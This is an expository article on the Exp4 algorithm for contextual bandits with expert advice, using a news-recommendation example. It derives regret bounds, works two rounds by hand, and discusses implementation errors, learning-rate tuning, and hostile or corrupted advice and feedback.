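# Exp4: combining expert advice in contextual bandits when some experts cannot be trusted

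## Decisions with expert advice and partial feedback

Exp4 is an algorithm for making repeated decisions with advice from several experts when the decision-maker sees only the result of the chosen option. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced it, and the name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation using expert advice". The algorithm keeps a weight for each expert and lowers the weight of those whose recommendations turn out badly. Over a long run, it does nearly as well as the best expert in the group without knowing in advance which one that is.

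The running example is a news site that features one of K stories for each visitor. The site has N recommendation rules that recommend different stories. One rule might favour the most popular story that hour, and another the story most like what the visitor has read before. Visitors arrive one at a time over T rounds. In each round, the site features a story and the visitor either clicks or doesn't.

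The stories are the *arms*, a term from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), which also gave bandit problems their name. The *context* is the information available before the choice, such as the visitor's reading history or the time of day. An *expert* is any source that makes a recommendation in each round, such as a program, a trained model or a person. In round t, expert i supplies an *advice vector*, a list of K probabilities that sum to one, where ξ_t^i(a) is the probability it gives to arm a. An expert that recommends a single story gives that story probability 1.

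Each arm a also has a *loss* ℓ_t(a) between 0 and 1 in round t. Here the loss is 0 if this visitor would click on story a and 1 if not. The learner observes only the loss of the featured story, and this restriction, together with the context, makes the problem a *contextual bandit*.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, modeled Yahoo!'s front page this way, except that they counted a click as a reward of 1 (a loss is one minus a reward). Their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that a story's chance of a click is a linear function of measured features of the visitor and the story, an assumption that Exp4 does not need. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, ran Exp4 on a log of more than 41 million front-page visits from May 2009, with about 21 candidate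 stories per visit. They sorted visitors into five clusters, and each expert was a table that assigned one story to each cluster. With 21 stories, there are 21⁵ such tables, or about four million experts.

Exp4 never uses the context directly. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the contexts as private to the experts, so the learner (the algorithm that makes the final choice) receives information about them only through the advice. A site could therefore run Exp4 without giving it access to users' profiles, as long as the rules that serve as experts had access. But if no rule uses the time of day, Exp4 will not learn that it matters.

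### Regret

Since the losses may be anything at all, a promise about the total loss would be empty: on a day when nobody clicks on anything, every method does badly. The usual yardstick is instead *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. An expert that spreads its advice over several arms takes the average of their losses, so its loss in round t is

y_t(i) = Σ_a ξ_t^i(a) ℓ_t(a),

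and if A_t is the arm that the learner chose in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(A_t) − min_i Σ_t y_t(i).

Regret measures a learner's performance relative to the best rule. If that rule gets clicks from three in a hundred visitors to the site, a learner with zero regret also gets about three.

Because the learner chooses at random, theorems usually bound one of two averages of R_T. *Expected regret* is the plain average of R_T. *Pseudo-regret* compares the learner with the expert that is best in expectation, rather than the one that turned out best. It is never larger than expected regret, so a bound on it is a weaker guarantee.

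Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses coin flips to show the difference between pseudo-regret and expected regret. Suppose that each visitor clicks on every story with probability one half, independently, and that each story has one rule that always recommends it. No story is better than any other, so pseudo-regret is zero whatever the learner does. But expected regret compares the learner with the luckiest story. With 100 stories and 10,000 visitors, the luckiest story will have roughly 125 fewer losses than the expected 5,000, and no method could have picked it out in advance. As the number of stories K and the number of rounds T grow, the gap approaches √(½ T ln K).

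### Hedge, when every loss is visible

It helps to first solve the easier problem of *full information*, where the learner sees every arm's loss after each round and can work out what every expert would have lost. Seldin's example is the stock market, where tomorrow's prices show how any portfolio would have done. His example of *bandit feedback* is medical treatment, where a doctor sees how the patient did on the prescribed drug but not how the same patient would have done on another.

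With full information, a learner that always follows the expert with the lowest loss so far can do badly against an opponent who can predict its choices. If there are two experts, the opponent can assign a loss of 1 to the expert the learner is about to follow and 0 to the other in every round. After T rounds, the learner has lost T, while the better expert has lost at most T/2. The learner can avoid this by randomizing its choices.

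The standard randomised method is Hedge, which Auer and colleagues credit to Freund and Schapire. It gives expert i the weight

q_t(i) = exp(−η L_{t−1}(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η L_{t−1}(j)),

where L_{t−1}(i) is the expert's total loss before round t, then draws an expert at random according to these weights and follows its advice. The learning rate η sets how sharply a loss lowers a weight. With η = 0.1 and three experts whose losses so far are 40, 50 and 60, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An expert that falls behind loses influence quickly, but its weight never reaches zero, so it can come back.

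The proof that this works is short enough to give. Let W_t be the sum over all experts of exp(−η L_t(i)), which starts at N. Seldin bounds its fall from both sides. In each round the sum shrinks at least by a factor that depends on Hedge's own expected loss in that round, and multiplying the rounds together gives

W_T ≤ N · exp(−η · (Hedge's expected loss) + η²T/2).

The sum also cannot be smaller than any one of its terms, so W_T is at least exp(−η · (best expert's loss)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

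expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

A small η makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to drop bad experts, and a large η makes the second term large because Hedge overreacts. Setting η = √(2 ln N / T) balances the two terms and gives a bound of √(2T ln N).

For 100 rules and 10,000 visitors, that is about 303 lost clicks, or 3% of the visits. Over a million visitors it is about 3,035, or 0.3%. The number of experts has little effect because it enters only through its logarithm. Going from a hundred rules to a million raises the loss over 10,000 visitors from 303 to 526. The bound can be improved by at most a factor of about two when T and N are large, because any method loses about half this much in the coin-flip example.

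### Estimating the losses nobody saw

The news site cannot run Hedge as it stands, because it doesn't know what would have happened with the other K − 1 stories. The remedy is to fill in the missing losses with estimates that are right on average. Let p_t(a) be the probability with which the learner chooses arm a in round t. The *importance-weighted estimate* of the loss of arm a is

ℓ̂_t(a) = ℓ_t(a) / p_t(a) if a is the chosen arm, and 0 otherwise.

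Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the arm goes unseen. Zhou (2015), in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, gives a two-line proof for rewards that the estimate is unbiased, and for losses it is the same. Given everything that happened before round t, and as long as p_t(a) is above zero,

E[ℓ̂_t(a)] = p_t(a) · ℓ_t(a)/p_t(a) + (1 − p_t(a)) · 0
= ℓ_t(a).

Without the division by p_t(a), the estimate would average p_t(a)ℓ_t(a), so stories that the site rarely features would appear to have low losses merely because it rarely features them.

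The estimate is noisy. Suppose that the site features a story with probability 0.05 and that the visitor would not click, so the true loss is 1. The estimate is then 20 when the site features the story and 0 otherwise. Its average is correct, but no single value is close to 1. The noise can grow as the probability of the choice falls, because the average square of the estimate can be as large as 1/p_t(a).

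Running Hedge directly on the arms, with these estimates in place of the true losses, gives Exp3, also from Auer and colleagues. Its regret against the best single arm is at most √(2TK ln K). This is larger than the bound for Hedge on K arms by a factor of √K, because Exp3 sees one loss per round instead of K. The bound holds despite the noise because the arms with the noisiest estimates are also the ones that Exp3 rarely chooses. But it compares Exp3 only with showing every visitor the best single story, and the site's goal is to do as well as the best rule.

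### Why not treat each expert as an arm?

Before presenting Exp4, Auer and colleagues consider the obvious approach of running Exp3 with the N experts as its arms. In each round, the site draws one expert according to the weights, features the story that expert recommends, and divides the loss by the probability of having drawn that expert. The analysis of Exp3 still holds with N in place of K, so the regret is at most √(2TN ln N).

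This is a valid algorithm with a poor guarantee. For 100 rules and 10,000 visitors, the bound is about 3,035, ten times that of Hedge. For 1,000 rules, it is over 11,700, which is more than the number of visitors, so it gives no useful guarantee. On the Yahoo! log, with four million experts and 41 million visits, the bound would be about 71 million lost clicks.

When experts are treated as arms, each observed loss updates only one expert. Suppose 40 of the 100 rules recommend the football story to a visitor, the site draws one of those 40, and the visitor ignores the story. All 40 rules gave the same bad advice, but only the drawn rule is penalized. Exp4 instead scores every expert on each observed loss, according to the probability that the expert gave to the featured story. This replaces N with K under the square root in the regret bound, except inside the logarithm. The advantage disappears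 when there are fewer experts than arms, and Zhou notes that treating experts as arms is reasonable when there are a few policies and very many arms.

### Adversaries that react

These bounds hold even if the losses follow no stable pattern and an opponent, the *adversary*, sets them to make the learner look as bad as possible. But it matters when the adversary chooses the losses. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines an *oblivious* adversary as one that fixes all the losses before the first round. An *adaptive* adversary may choose each round's losses after seeing what the learner did in earlier rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi illustrate this with a rigged casino, whose owner can watch how a gambler plays and adjust the machines. They point out that the distinction matters only if the learner randomises, because an adversary can simulate a deterministic learner in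 advance.

Pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal against an oblivious adversary with fixed losses, but they can differ against an adaptive one. Regret also becomes hard to interpret against an adaptive adversary, because it is calculated from the losses that actually occurred, not those that would have occurred if the learner had followed a different expert. Suppose that after the first piece of clickbait, visitors to the news site permanently stop clicking on anything. Every later story then has a loss of 1, whichever rule recommended it, so the site's regret stops growing, even though the site would have kept its readers if it had followed a rule that avoids clickbait from the start.

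Auer and colleagues state that their regret bounds hold, in this limited sense, even against an adversary who knows the algorithm and its past random draws, but they leave the reader to check this.

### Four ways for trust to fail

An adversary of this kind controls the losses, but any loss the learner sees is real. The advice or the reported outcome can also be unreliable. We distinguish four cases because their remedies differ.

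*Biased advice* contains systematic errors that are not meant to harm the learner. News recommenders that never explore create "biased feedback loops" (Zhang, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Stage Neural Contextual Bandits for Personalised News Recommendation*). A rule trained on clicks from such a system may underrate science stories because the system rarely featured them.

*Hostile advice* comes from an expert that chooses its recommendations to raise the learner's loss. For example, a rival publisher might supply the site with a rule that gives sound advice until it gains a large weight, then recommends stories that readers don't want.

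*Advice that changes with the learner's behaviour* depends on which arms the learner chose earlier. The expert need not be malicious. For example, a rule that retrains every night on the site's own clicks can learn only about the stories the site featured, so its advice tomorrow depends on how much weight the site gave it today.

Feedback is *corrupted* when the observed losses differ from the true losses used to judge the learner. For example, if a click farm opens a worthless story ten thousand times, the site records losses of 0 where its actual readers would have produced losses of 1, and every expert that recommended the story, honest or not, gets credit for it.

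## Running Exp4 round by round

Exp4 runs Hedge over the experts, using importance-weighted estimates in place of the losses the site could not see. For each expert i, the site stores L̂(i), the expert's estimated total loss so far, which starts at zero. Each round t has five steps.

1. Turn the totals into weights that sum to one: q_t(i) = exp(−η L̂_{t−1}(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η L̂_{t−1}(j)).
2. Collect the advice vectors and average them with these weights: p_t(a) = Σ_i q_t(i) ξ_t^i(a).
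3. Draw an arm A_t at random with the probabilities p_t, and observe its loss ℓ_t(A_t).
4. Estimate the loss of every arm: ℓ̂_t(a) = ℓ_t(a)/p_t(a) for the drawn arm, and 0 for the others.
5. Charge each expert ŷ_t(i) = Σ_a ξ_t^i(a) ℓ̂_t(a), and add the charge to its total: L̂_t(i) = L̂_{t−1}(i) + ŷ_t(i).

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present the algorithm in this form, as does Seldin. The learning rate η is the only number to choose in advance, and a good value for it follows from the regret guarantee.

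The sum in step 5 has at most one nonzero term, the one for the drawn arm. An expert's estimated loss for the round is therefore that arm's estimated loss times the probability the expert gave it. If the arm's estimated loss is 3, an expert that put all its probability on the arm gets an estimated loss of 3, one that gave it probability one half gets 1.5, and one that gave it none gets 0.

On average, the charge to expert i equals its true loss y_t(i). Every expert's weight stays above zero, so p_t(a) is positive for any arm a to which at least one expert gives some probability. The site never draws an arm that no expert recommends, but no expert's loss depends on that arm.

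### Experts that the site did not follow

The update does not depend on which expert the site followed. The site could draw the arm in two stages, first an expert according to the weights and then an arm from that expert's advice, which is how McMahan and Feldman (2012) set up the problem in *Contextual Bandits*. Each arm's overall probability would still be p_t(a).

Scoring every expert that recommended the drawn arm also makes the loss estimates less noisy. In their example, a search engine has four experts with equal weights. The first two recommend an ad for petunias and the other two an ad for local florists. The algorithm follows the first expert, and the user doesn't click. Exp3, run with the experts as its arms, would assign the first expert an estimated loss of 1/(1/4) = 4 and the second a loss of 0. Exp4 assigns both a loss of 1/(1/2) = 2, because both recommended the ad the user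 ignored.

If the petunia ad has a loss of 1, both methods give the second expert an estimated loss that averages 1. With Exp3 the estimate is 4 in a quarter of such rounds and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 3. With Exp4 it is 2 in half of them and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1. The improvement comes entirely from agreement between experts. If all four had recommended different ads, the probability of each ad would equal the weight of the one expert recommending it, and the two methods would be identical.

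### Two rounds by hand

This example has three experts, A, B and C, three stories, and a learning rate of η = 0.2. That rate is much larger than a long run would need, but it makes the changes easy to see. In both rounds below, the visitor doesn't click, so the loss is 1.

| Round | Expert | Weight before | Advice (arms 1, 2, 3) | Charge | Total so far | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
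| 1 | A | 0.333 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.392 |
| 1 | B | 0.333 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.392 |
| 1 | C | 0.333 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.215 |
| 2 | A | 0.392 | ½, ½, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.465 |
| 2 | B | 0.392 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.549 | 2.549 | 0.279 |
| 2 | C | 0.215 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.255 |

In round 1 the weights are equal, so the arms have probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The site draws arm 2, whose estimated loss is 1/(1/3) = 3. Only C recommended that arm, so C's estimated loss is also 3, and its unnormalised weight falls from 1 to e^(−0.6) = 0.549. Dividing by the new sum, 2.549, gives normalised weights of 0.392, 0.392 and 0.215.

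In round 2, A splits its advice equally between arms 1 and 2, so arm 1 has probability 0.392 × ½ = 0.196. Arm 2 gets the same amount from A plus 0.215 from C, for a total of 0.411, and arm 3 gets 0.392 from B. The site draws arm 3, whose estimated loss is 1/0.392 = 2.549. B put all its probability on arm 3, so its estimated loss is also 2.549, and its unnormalised weight becomes e^(−0.51) = 0.601. The normalised weights of A, B and C are now about 0.465, 0.279 and 0.255.

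B and C have each recommended one story that failed, but B received a smaller penalty because the site was more likely to draw B's story. C's share rose in round 2 only because B's fell.

A leads partly through luck. In round 1 it recommended arm 1, which the site didn't feature, so its total estimated loss of zero is no evidence that anyone would have clicked on arm 1. If the site had drawn arm 1 and the visitor had ignored it, A and B would each have had an estimated loss of 1.5, and the weights would have been 0.299, 0.299 and 0.403, with C in front. The site can learn very little from two rounds, and the estimates become useful only after enough rounds for their errors to cancel out.

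If the site had instead drawn arm 2 in round 2 and seen a loss of 1, the estimate would have been 2.430. C's estimated loss for the round would have been the full 2.430 and A's half of that, and the weights would have been 0.370, 0.471 and 0.159.

If each expert's charge is multiplied by its weight before the round, the products add up to the observed loss, which makes a good test of any implementation. Here ⅓ × 3 = 1 in round 1, and 0.392 × 2.549 = 1 in round 2. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove this identity in general as a step towards the regret bound. It implies that no expert can be charged more than 1/q_t(i) in one round. An expert with a weight of 0.5 can be charged at most 2, but one with a weight of 0.001 can be charged as much as 1,000 if the site draws an arm that only it recommended.

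### The 2002 version

Auer and colleagues wrote Exp4 for rewards, where a click counts as 1 and its absence as 0. The weights go up after a success instead of down after a failure. Their version also mixes in some uniform exploration. With a parameter γ between 0 and 1, the probability of each arm is

p_t(a) = (1 − γ) Σ_i q_t(i) ξ_t^i(a) + γ/K,

so that in a fraction γ of rounds the site in effect ignores its experts and features a random story. It then divides the observed reward by p_t(a), as before, credits each expert in proportion to its advice, and multiplies the expert's weight by exp(γ/K × credit). The ratio γ/K does the job of η, which means that a single number controls both how fast the weights move and how often the site explores. To match η = 0.2 with three stories, γ would have to be 0.6, and the site would pick at random 60% of the time.

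This version would not have changed any weights in the two rounds above, since both rewards were 0. If the visitor in round 1 had clicked on arm 2, C's weight would have grown by a factor of e^(0.6) = 1.82, and the weights would have become 0.262, 0.262 and 0.477. The loss form leaves the weights unchanged after a click. On a site where 3% of visitors click, the 2002 version adjusts its weights in about 3 rounds of every 100, and the loss form adjusts them in the other 97.

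Seldin explains why Exp4 needs the extra exploration with rewards but not with losses. With rewards, featuring a story can only help the experts that recommended it. An early lucky click raises their weight, so the site features their stories more often and has fewer chances to discover something better. With losses, featuring a story can only lower the weight of the experts that recommended it. If the visitor doesn't click, probability moves to the other experts, and the site tries their stories without extra exploration.

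The same asymmetry appears in the proof. The regret bound relies on the inequality e^x ≤ 1 + x + x²/2, which holds only when x is zero or negative. In the loss form, x is −η times a charge, so it is never positive, however large the charge. In the reward form, x is positive, so Auer and colleagues use a different inequality that requires x to be at most 1. The proof needs mixing to meet this requirement. Mixing gives every arm a probability of at least γ/K, so no credit exceeds K/γ, and x, which is the credit times γ/K, is at most 1.

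Their theorem also assumes that the pool includes the *uniform expert*, which always gives every arm probability 1/K. This requirement is separate from the mixing, although both involve choosing at random. One error term in the proof contains the total reward of random choice, which the proof replaces with the total reward of the best expert. That step is valid only if the best expert does at least as well as random choice, and including the uniform expert guarantees this. Adding it barely changes ln N. Auer and colleagues note that the theorem needs only some fixed weighted average of the experts' advice to be uniform in every round. A pool with one constant expert for each story already meets this condition.

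Later versions dropped the uniform expert and usually the mixing too. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also analyse a loss form that keeps the mixing. They don't need the uniform expert because they bound the loss from the random rounds directly. No arm can lose more than 1 per round, so mixing adds at most γT to the total loss. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 visitors, the site loses at most 100 clicks. Mixing is still useful when a site wants every story to have a minimum probability of being shown, for example because it plans to reuse its data.

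### Time and memory

Exp4 needs to store only N totals between rounds. In each round, averaging the advice takes about N × K multiplications if the experts spread their probabilities over many arms, or N additions if each names a single arm. Updating the totals takes N more steps, because the update uses only the probability each expert gave to the drawn arm.

Exp4's computation grows with N, even though its regret grows only with ln N. Storing the totals for the four million experts on the Yahoo! log takes only 33 megabytes, but updating all of them at every visit would take about 170 trillion operations.

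The site can run Exp4 with much less work when the pool contains every possible table from clusters to stories, as that one did. A table's estimated total loss is the sum of its losses in the five clusters, so its weight is a product of five factors. When the site adds up and normalizes the weights of all the tables that assign a given story to the current visitor's cluster, the factors for the other four clusters cancel. Exp4 then reduces to running Exp3 on the stories separately in each cluster, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call S-Exp3. This method makes the same choices with the same probabilities and stores 5 × 21 = 105 numbers instead of four million. Most pools don't have such a regular structure, so the site has to consult every expert.

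The site doesn't have to collect all the advice while the visitor waits, however. With a two-stage draw, it can ask one expert, feature the story, and collect the rest afterwards, as long as it uses the weights and context from the moment of the draw.

### Numerical underflow

In a naive implementation, the weights in step 1 eventually become zero. In standard double-precision arithmetic, exp(−x) becomes exactly zero once x passes about 745, which happens at η = 0.2 when an expert's total passes about 3,725. On a news site where 97% of visitors click on nothing, every expert reaches that total in fewer than 4,000 visits, and then the program divides zero by zero. A smaller learning rate only delays the problem.

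The remedy is to subtract the smallest total from every total before taking exponentials. The weights don't change, because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. With totals of 10,000, 10,005 and 10,010 and η = 0.2, the direct calculation gives three zeros. After the subtraction, the exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Some programs store the weights and multiply them by exp(−η × charge) in each round, much as the 2002 pseudocode does for rewards. This is riskier, because an expert whose weight rounds down to zero can never regain influence. Storing the totals avoids this and also lets the site change η during a run and apply the new value to the whole history, as the versions by Seldin and by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi do.

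A related error can occur when drawing the arm. Rounding may make the probabilities add up to slightly less than one, and a sampling routine that doesn't account for this can then return the last arm in the list, even if its probability is zero. The estimate in step 4 then divides by zero.

### Logging the wrong probability

The estimate is unbiased only if the site divides by the probability with which it actually drew the arm. If the true probability is p and the site divides by p′ instead, the average estimate is p/p′ times the true loss.

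The two-stage draw makes this mistake easy. Suppose that in round 1 above, the program logs the probability that the expert it follows gave to the drawn arm, which is always 1, instead of the arm's overall probability, which is ⅔ for arm 1 and ⅓ for arm 2. If no visitor would click on either story, the average charge should be 1 for all three experts, but it is now ⅔ for A and B and ⅓ for C. C looks twice as good as the others only because fewer experts recommend its arm.

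Delayed rewards cause the same error. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that ran contextual bandits on MSN's news site, among others. Clicks reach such a system seconds or even days after the choice, often through a separate data path. By then other visitors have changed the weights, so a program that recomputes the probability when the click arrives gets the wrong value. The Decision Service records the context, the chosen arm and its probability when it makes the decision, and adds the reward later.

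Exp4 also needs that record to include the probability that each expert gave to the drawn arm, which may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. At MSN, independent processes could update features such as browsing history between the decision and the learning step, so the same rule might give different advice if the site ran it again.

The site receives no signal when a visitor doesn't click, so it must also decide how long to wait before counting a loss. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the system learns from each reward as it comes in, stories that get quick clicks, such as clickbait, can temporarily look better than they are. Their system waits the same length of time for every visit before it passes the record on.

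### Changing the arm after the draw

The last error happens outside the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues report that MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, such as breaking news, overriding the system's choice. Typical systems record only the story that appeared on the page, not the one the algorithm chose.

Suppose Exp4 gave the locked story a probability of 0.05. Every visitor now sees the story, so its real probability is 1, but the log still records 0.05. Each visitor who doesn't click therefore adds an estimated loss of 20 instead of 1. After a hundred such visitors, each expert that recommended the story has an estimated loss of about 2,000 instead of about 100. If no expert recommended it, the logged probability is zero and the estimate is undefined.

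If the editors' decision doesn't depend on which story the algorithm drew, the site can leave out the rounds they override. That doesn't work when the override depends on the draw. If an editor replaces story 2 whenever it comes up, leaving out those rounds means that story 2 never incurs a loss, and the experts who recommend it gain weight even though nobody sees it. The site should apply a rule like that before the draw by removing the story from the list, asking the experts for advice on the remaining stories, and logging the resulting probabilities.

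A check on the log catches many of these errors. For each story, take 1/p_t(a) in the rounds where the log shows that story and 0 in the others, then average over all rounds. If the story had some chance of appearing in every round, the average should be close to 1. For the locked story, the average would be 20.

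## What the regret guarantee says and how to set the learning rate

With a well-chosen learning rate, Exp4's regret, averaged over its random draws, is at most √(2TK ln N). If the news site chooses among 10 stories using 100 rules, it loses at most about 3,035 clicks over 100,000 visitors, or 3% of the visits. The proof is short and also gives the learning rate.

### The proof

Seldin repeats the argument for Hedge, with Exp4's charges in place of the true losses. Let W_t be the sum over all experts of exp(−η L̂_t(i)), which starts at N. Dividing the sum after round t by the sum before it gives

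W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_i q_t(i) exp(−η ŷ_t(i)).

Because charges are never negative, the inequality e^x ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 applies to each exponential:

W_t / W_{t−1} ≤ 1 − η Σ_i q_t(i) ŷ_t(i) + (η²/2) Σ_i q_t(i) ŷ_t(i)².

The right-hand side has the form 1 + x, which is at most e^x. As in the proof for Hedge, multiplying the rounds together limits W_T from above, and the term of any one expert k limits it from below. Taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves

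Σ_t Σ_i q_t(i) ŷ_t(i) − L̂_T(k) ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σ_t Σ_i q_t(i) ŷ_t(i)².

This inequality holds in every run and for any nonnegative charges. To bound the regret with it, we need to know how large each sum is.

The weighted sum of the charges in a round equals the observed loss ℓ_t(A_t), the same identity used to test the code, so the double sum on the left is the site's total loss. Each charge equals, on average, the expert's true loss in that round, so L̂_T(k) equals, on average, the true total loss of expert k.

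That leaves the squares. An expert's charge is the average of the arms' estimated losses, weighted by its advice. Jensen's inequality states that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. For example, an expert that splits its advice between an arm with an estimated loss of 3 and an arm with an estimate of 0 has a charge of 1.5. The square of that is 2.25, while the average of the squares is 4.5. Applying this to every expert gives

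Σ_i q_t(i) ŷ_t(i)² ≤ Σ_i q_t(i) Σ_a ξ_t^i(a) ℓ̂_t(a)² = Σ_a p_t(a) ℓ̂_t(a)²,

where the equality is just the definition of p_t. The estimate ℓ̂_t(a) equals ℓ_t(a)/p_t(a) with probability p_t(a) and is otherwise zero, so the average of the last sum over the site's random draw is

Σ_a p_t(a) · p_t(a) · ℓ_t(a)²/p_t(a)² = Σ_a ℓ_t(a)² ≤ K.

The probabilities cancel. For a story with probability 0.05, the estimated loss of 20 squares to 400. The factor p_t(a) in the sum reduces that to 20, and since this happens in only one round out of 20, the average contribution is 1. Seldin calls this cancellation "the bandit magic". It explains why very large estimated losses for rarely followed experts do not spoil the bound.

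Putting the pieces together, for every expert k,

E[the site's total loss] − E[expert k's total loss] ≤ (ln N)/η + ηKT/2.

The bound holds for every expert, including the one that is best in expectation, so it bounds the pseudo-regret. If the adversary fixes all losses and advice in advance, the pseudo-regret equals the expected regret, but against an adaptive adversary the proof bounds only the pseudo-regret. In both cases the bound applies to the average over possible runs. The regret in a single run can be much higher, which is why variants of Exp4 with high-probability bounds exist.

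### Choosing the learning rate

The term (ln N)/η falls as η grows, and the term ηKT/2 rises. They are equal at

η = √(2 ln N / (KT)),

and there the sum is smallest, at √(2TK ln N). For 10 stories, 100 rules and 100,000 visitors, the formula gives η ≈ 0.00303, and each term contributes about 1,517.

An expert whose estimated total loss is (ln N)/η, or about 1,517, higher than the leader's has 1/N of the leader's weight. So a rule needs to be about 1,517 estimated losses ahead of all 99 others before it has half of the total weight. If one rule gets clicks from 4% of visitors and the others from 3%, it leads by only 1,000 clicks after 100,000 visitors. If the estimates match the true totals, its weight is then about 17%. Exp4 still gives most of the weight to other rules at the end of the run, but its regret cannot be more than 1,000, since following any of those rules loses only one click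 per 100 visitors. The worst cases for the bound are those where the best rule's lead is large enough to matter but too small for the site to detect quickly.

A moderate error in η does little harm. Setting η to twice or half its best value raises the bound by a quarter, to 3,794, while setting it to ten times or a tenth of that value raises the bound to 15,326. The rate of 0.2 in the worked example, chosen to make the changes visible, would give a bound of about 100,023, which is more than the number of visitors.

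The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of rules raises it exactly as much as doubling the number of stories. Going from 100 rules to 10,000 raises the bound from 3,035 to about 4,292, and so does going from 10 stories to 20. On the Yahoo! log, the bound for Exp4 is about 162,000 lost clicks, or 0.4% of the visits, whereas treating the rules as arms gave a useless bound of 71 million.

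In the proof, K can be the number of arms that at least one expert recommends in a given round, because an arm with probability zero adds nothing to the sum of squares. If the 100 rules never recommend more than 3 different stories to the same visitor, the site can set K = 3 in the formulas, which raises the learning rate to 0.0055 and lowers the regret bound to 1,662.

### When clicks are rare

A regret of 3% per round is about as large as the click rate on many sites. If the best rule gets clicks from 3% of 100,000 visitors, it collects 3,000 clicks, and a site that collected none would still be within the bound of 3,035. To guarantee that the site loses at most a tenth of the best rule's clicks, the run needs more than ten million visitors.

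The original reward form does better here. Auer and colleagues proved that its regret is at most

(e − 1) γ G + (K ln N)/γ,

where G is the total reward of the best expert and γ is the fraction of rounds in which the site features a random story. The number of rounds does not appear. With G = 3,000, the best γ is about 0.094, and the bound is about 974 clicks, so the site keeps at least 2,000 of the 3,000. If rewards are common, the order reverses. When G is close to T, the reward form's bound is 5,626, nearly twice that of the loss form.

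The loss form has the same advantage when losses are rare, for example when the arms are medical treatments that seldom fail. The average sum of squares in the proof is Σ_a ℓ_t(a)², and K is a loose bound on it if most losses are zero. If every arm has a loss of 1 in only 3% of rounds, the sum averages 0.03K, and tuning the learning rate to this average gives a regret bound of 526 instead of 3,035.

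Both improvements require guessing how rare the rare outcome is. For Exp3, Auer and colleagues avoid the guess by starting with a low value for the best arm's total reward, running until some arm's estimated total approaches it, and then restarting with a value four times as high.

### When the number of rounds is unknown

The formula for η contains T, the number of visitors, which a news site doesn't know in advance. The simplest solution is to guess T. If the guess is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the bound is 6% higher than with perfect tuning. If it is wrong by a factor of four, the bound is 25% higher.

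Guessing T far too low does more damage. With a fixed η, the term ηKT/2 grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average regret per round never falls below ηK/2. For η = 0.00303 and 10 stories, that minimum is 1.5% of visits, however long the site runs.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi instead let the rate fall over time, with η_t = √(ln N / (tK)) in round t. For 10 stories and 100 rules it starts at 0.68, is down to 0.068 after 100 visitors and to 0.0021 after 100,000. Their version of the proof gives

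(ln N)/η_T + (K/2) Σ_t η_t.

The sum of 1/√t over the first T rounds is at most 2√T, so each of the two terms is at most √(TK ln N), and the regret is at most 2√(TK ln N). This bound is 4,292 in the example, √2 times the bound for a perfectly tuned fixed rate, and it holds for every T at once. The site must recompute the weights from the stored totals with the new rate in each round, as the numerically safe implementation already does.

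A fixed rate has a better bound than this schedule if the guess at T is right to within a factor of almost six. A site that plans a two-week trial can therefore use a fixed rate, and one that will run Exp4 indefinitely should use the schedule.

Auer and colleagues handle variants of Exp3 with an older method, which restarts the algorithm each time the horizon runs out and doubles the horizon. Applied to Exp4, this can raise the bound by a factor of up to 3.4, to about 10,360, because the algorithm has to learn the weights from scratch after each restart. Seldin considers a falling learning rate "much more elegant".

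### What the guarantee leaves out

Regret is measured against the best rule in the pool, so the bound holds even if every rule in the pool is bad. The site can't tell from the regret whether its rules are good, so it also has to track its click rate.

Regret also compares the algorithm with a single expert for the whole run. If one expert is best on weekdays and another on weekends, switching between them would beat either one alone, but low regret only means doing about as well as the better of the two. The site's operators, if they suspect such a pattern, can add an expert that follows the first on weekdays and the second on weekends. Going from 100 experts to 101 adds less than four clicks to the bound.

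The regret bound is much larger when the algorithm must compete with every possible pattern of switches. Exp3.S, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues, does this for arms instead of experts. It competes with any sequence of arms that switches at most S − 1 times, and its regret bound is 2√(e − 1) · √(KT(S ln(KT) + e)). For 10 arms, 100,000 rounds and S = 10, that is about 31,000, or 31% of the rounds.

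The guarantee has a less obvious limit when experts change. Slivkins assumes that the experts' recommendations are all fixed in advance, so the experts cannot learn. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi let the advice depend on the arms that the learner drew earlier. The proof still works because it only needs the advice for round t to be settled before the draw in round t. But the result has a different meaning, because y_t(k) is the loss of the advice that expert k actually gave in this run.

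If a rule retrains on the site's own clicks, its advice may stay mediocre only because the site gave it little weight. The rule might have become the best in the pool if the site had followed it from the start. But the regret bound compares the site with the mediocre advice the rule actually gave, so regret does not count the clicks lost this way.

### The best possible rate

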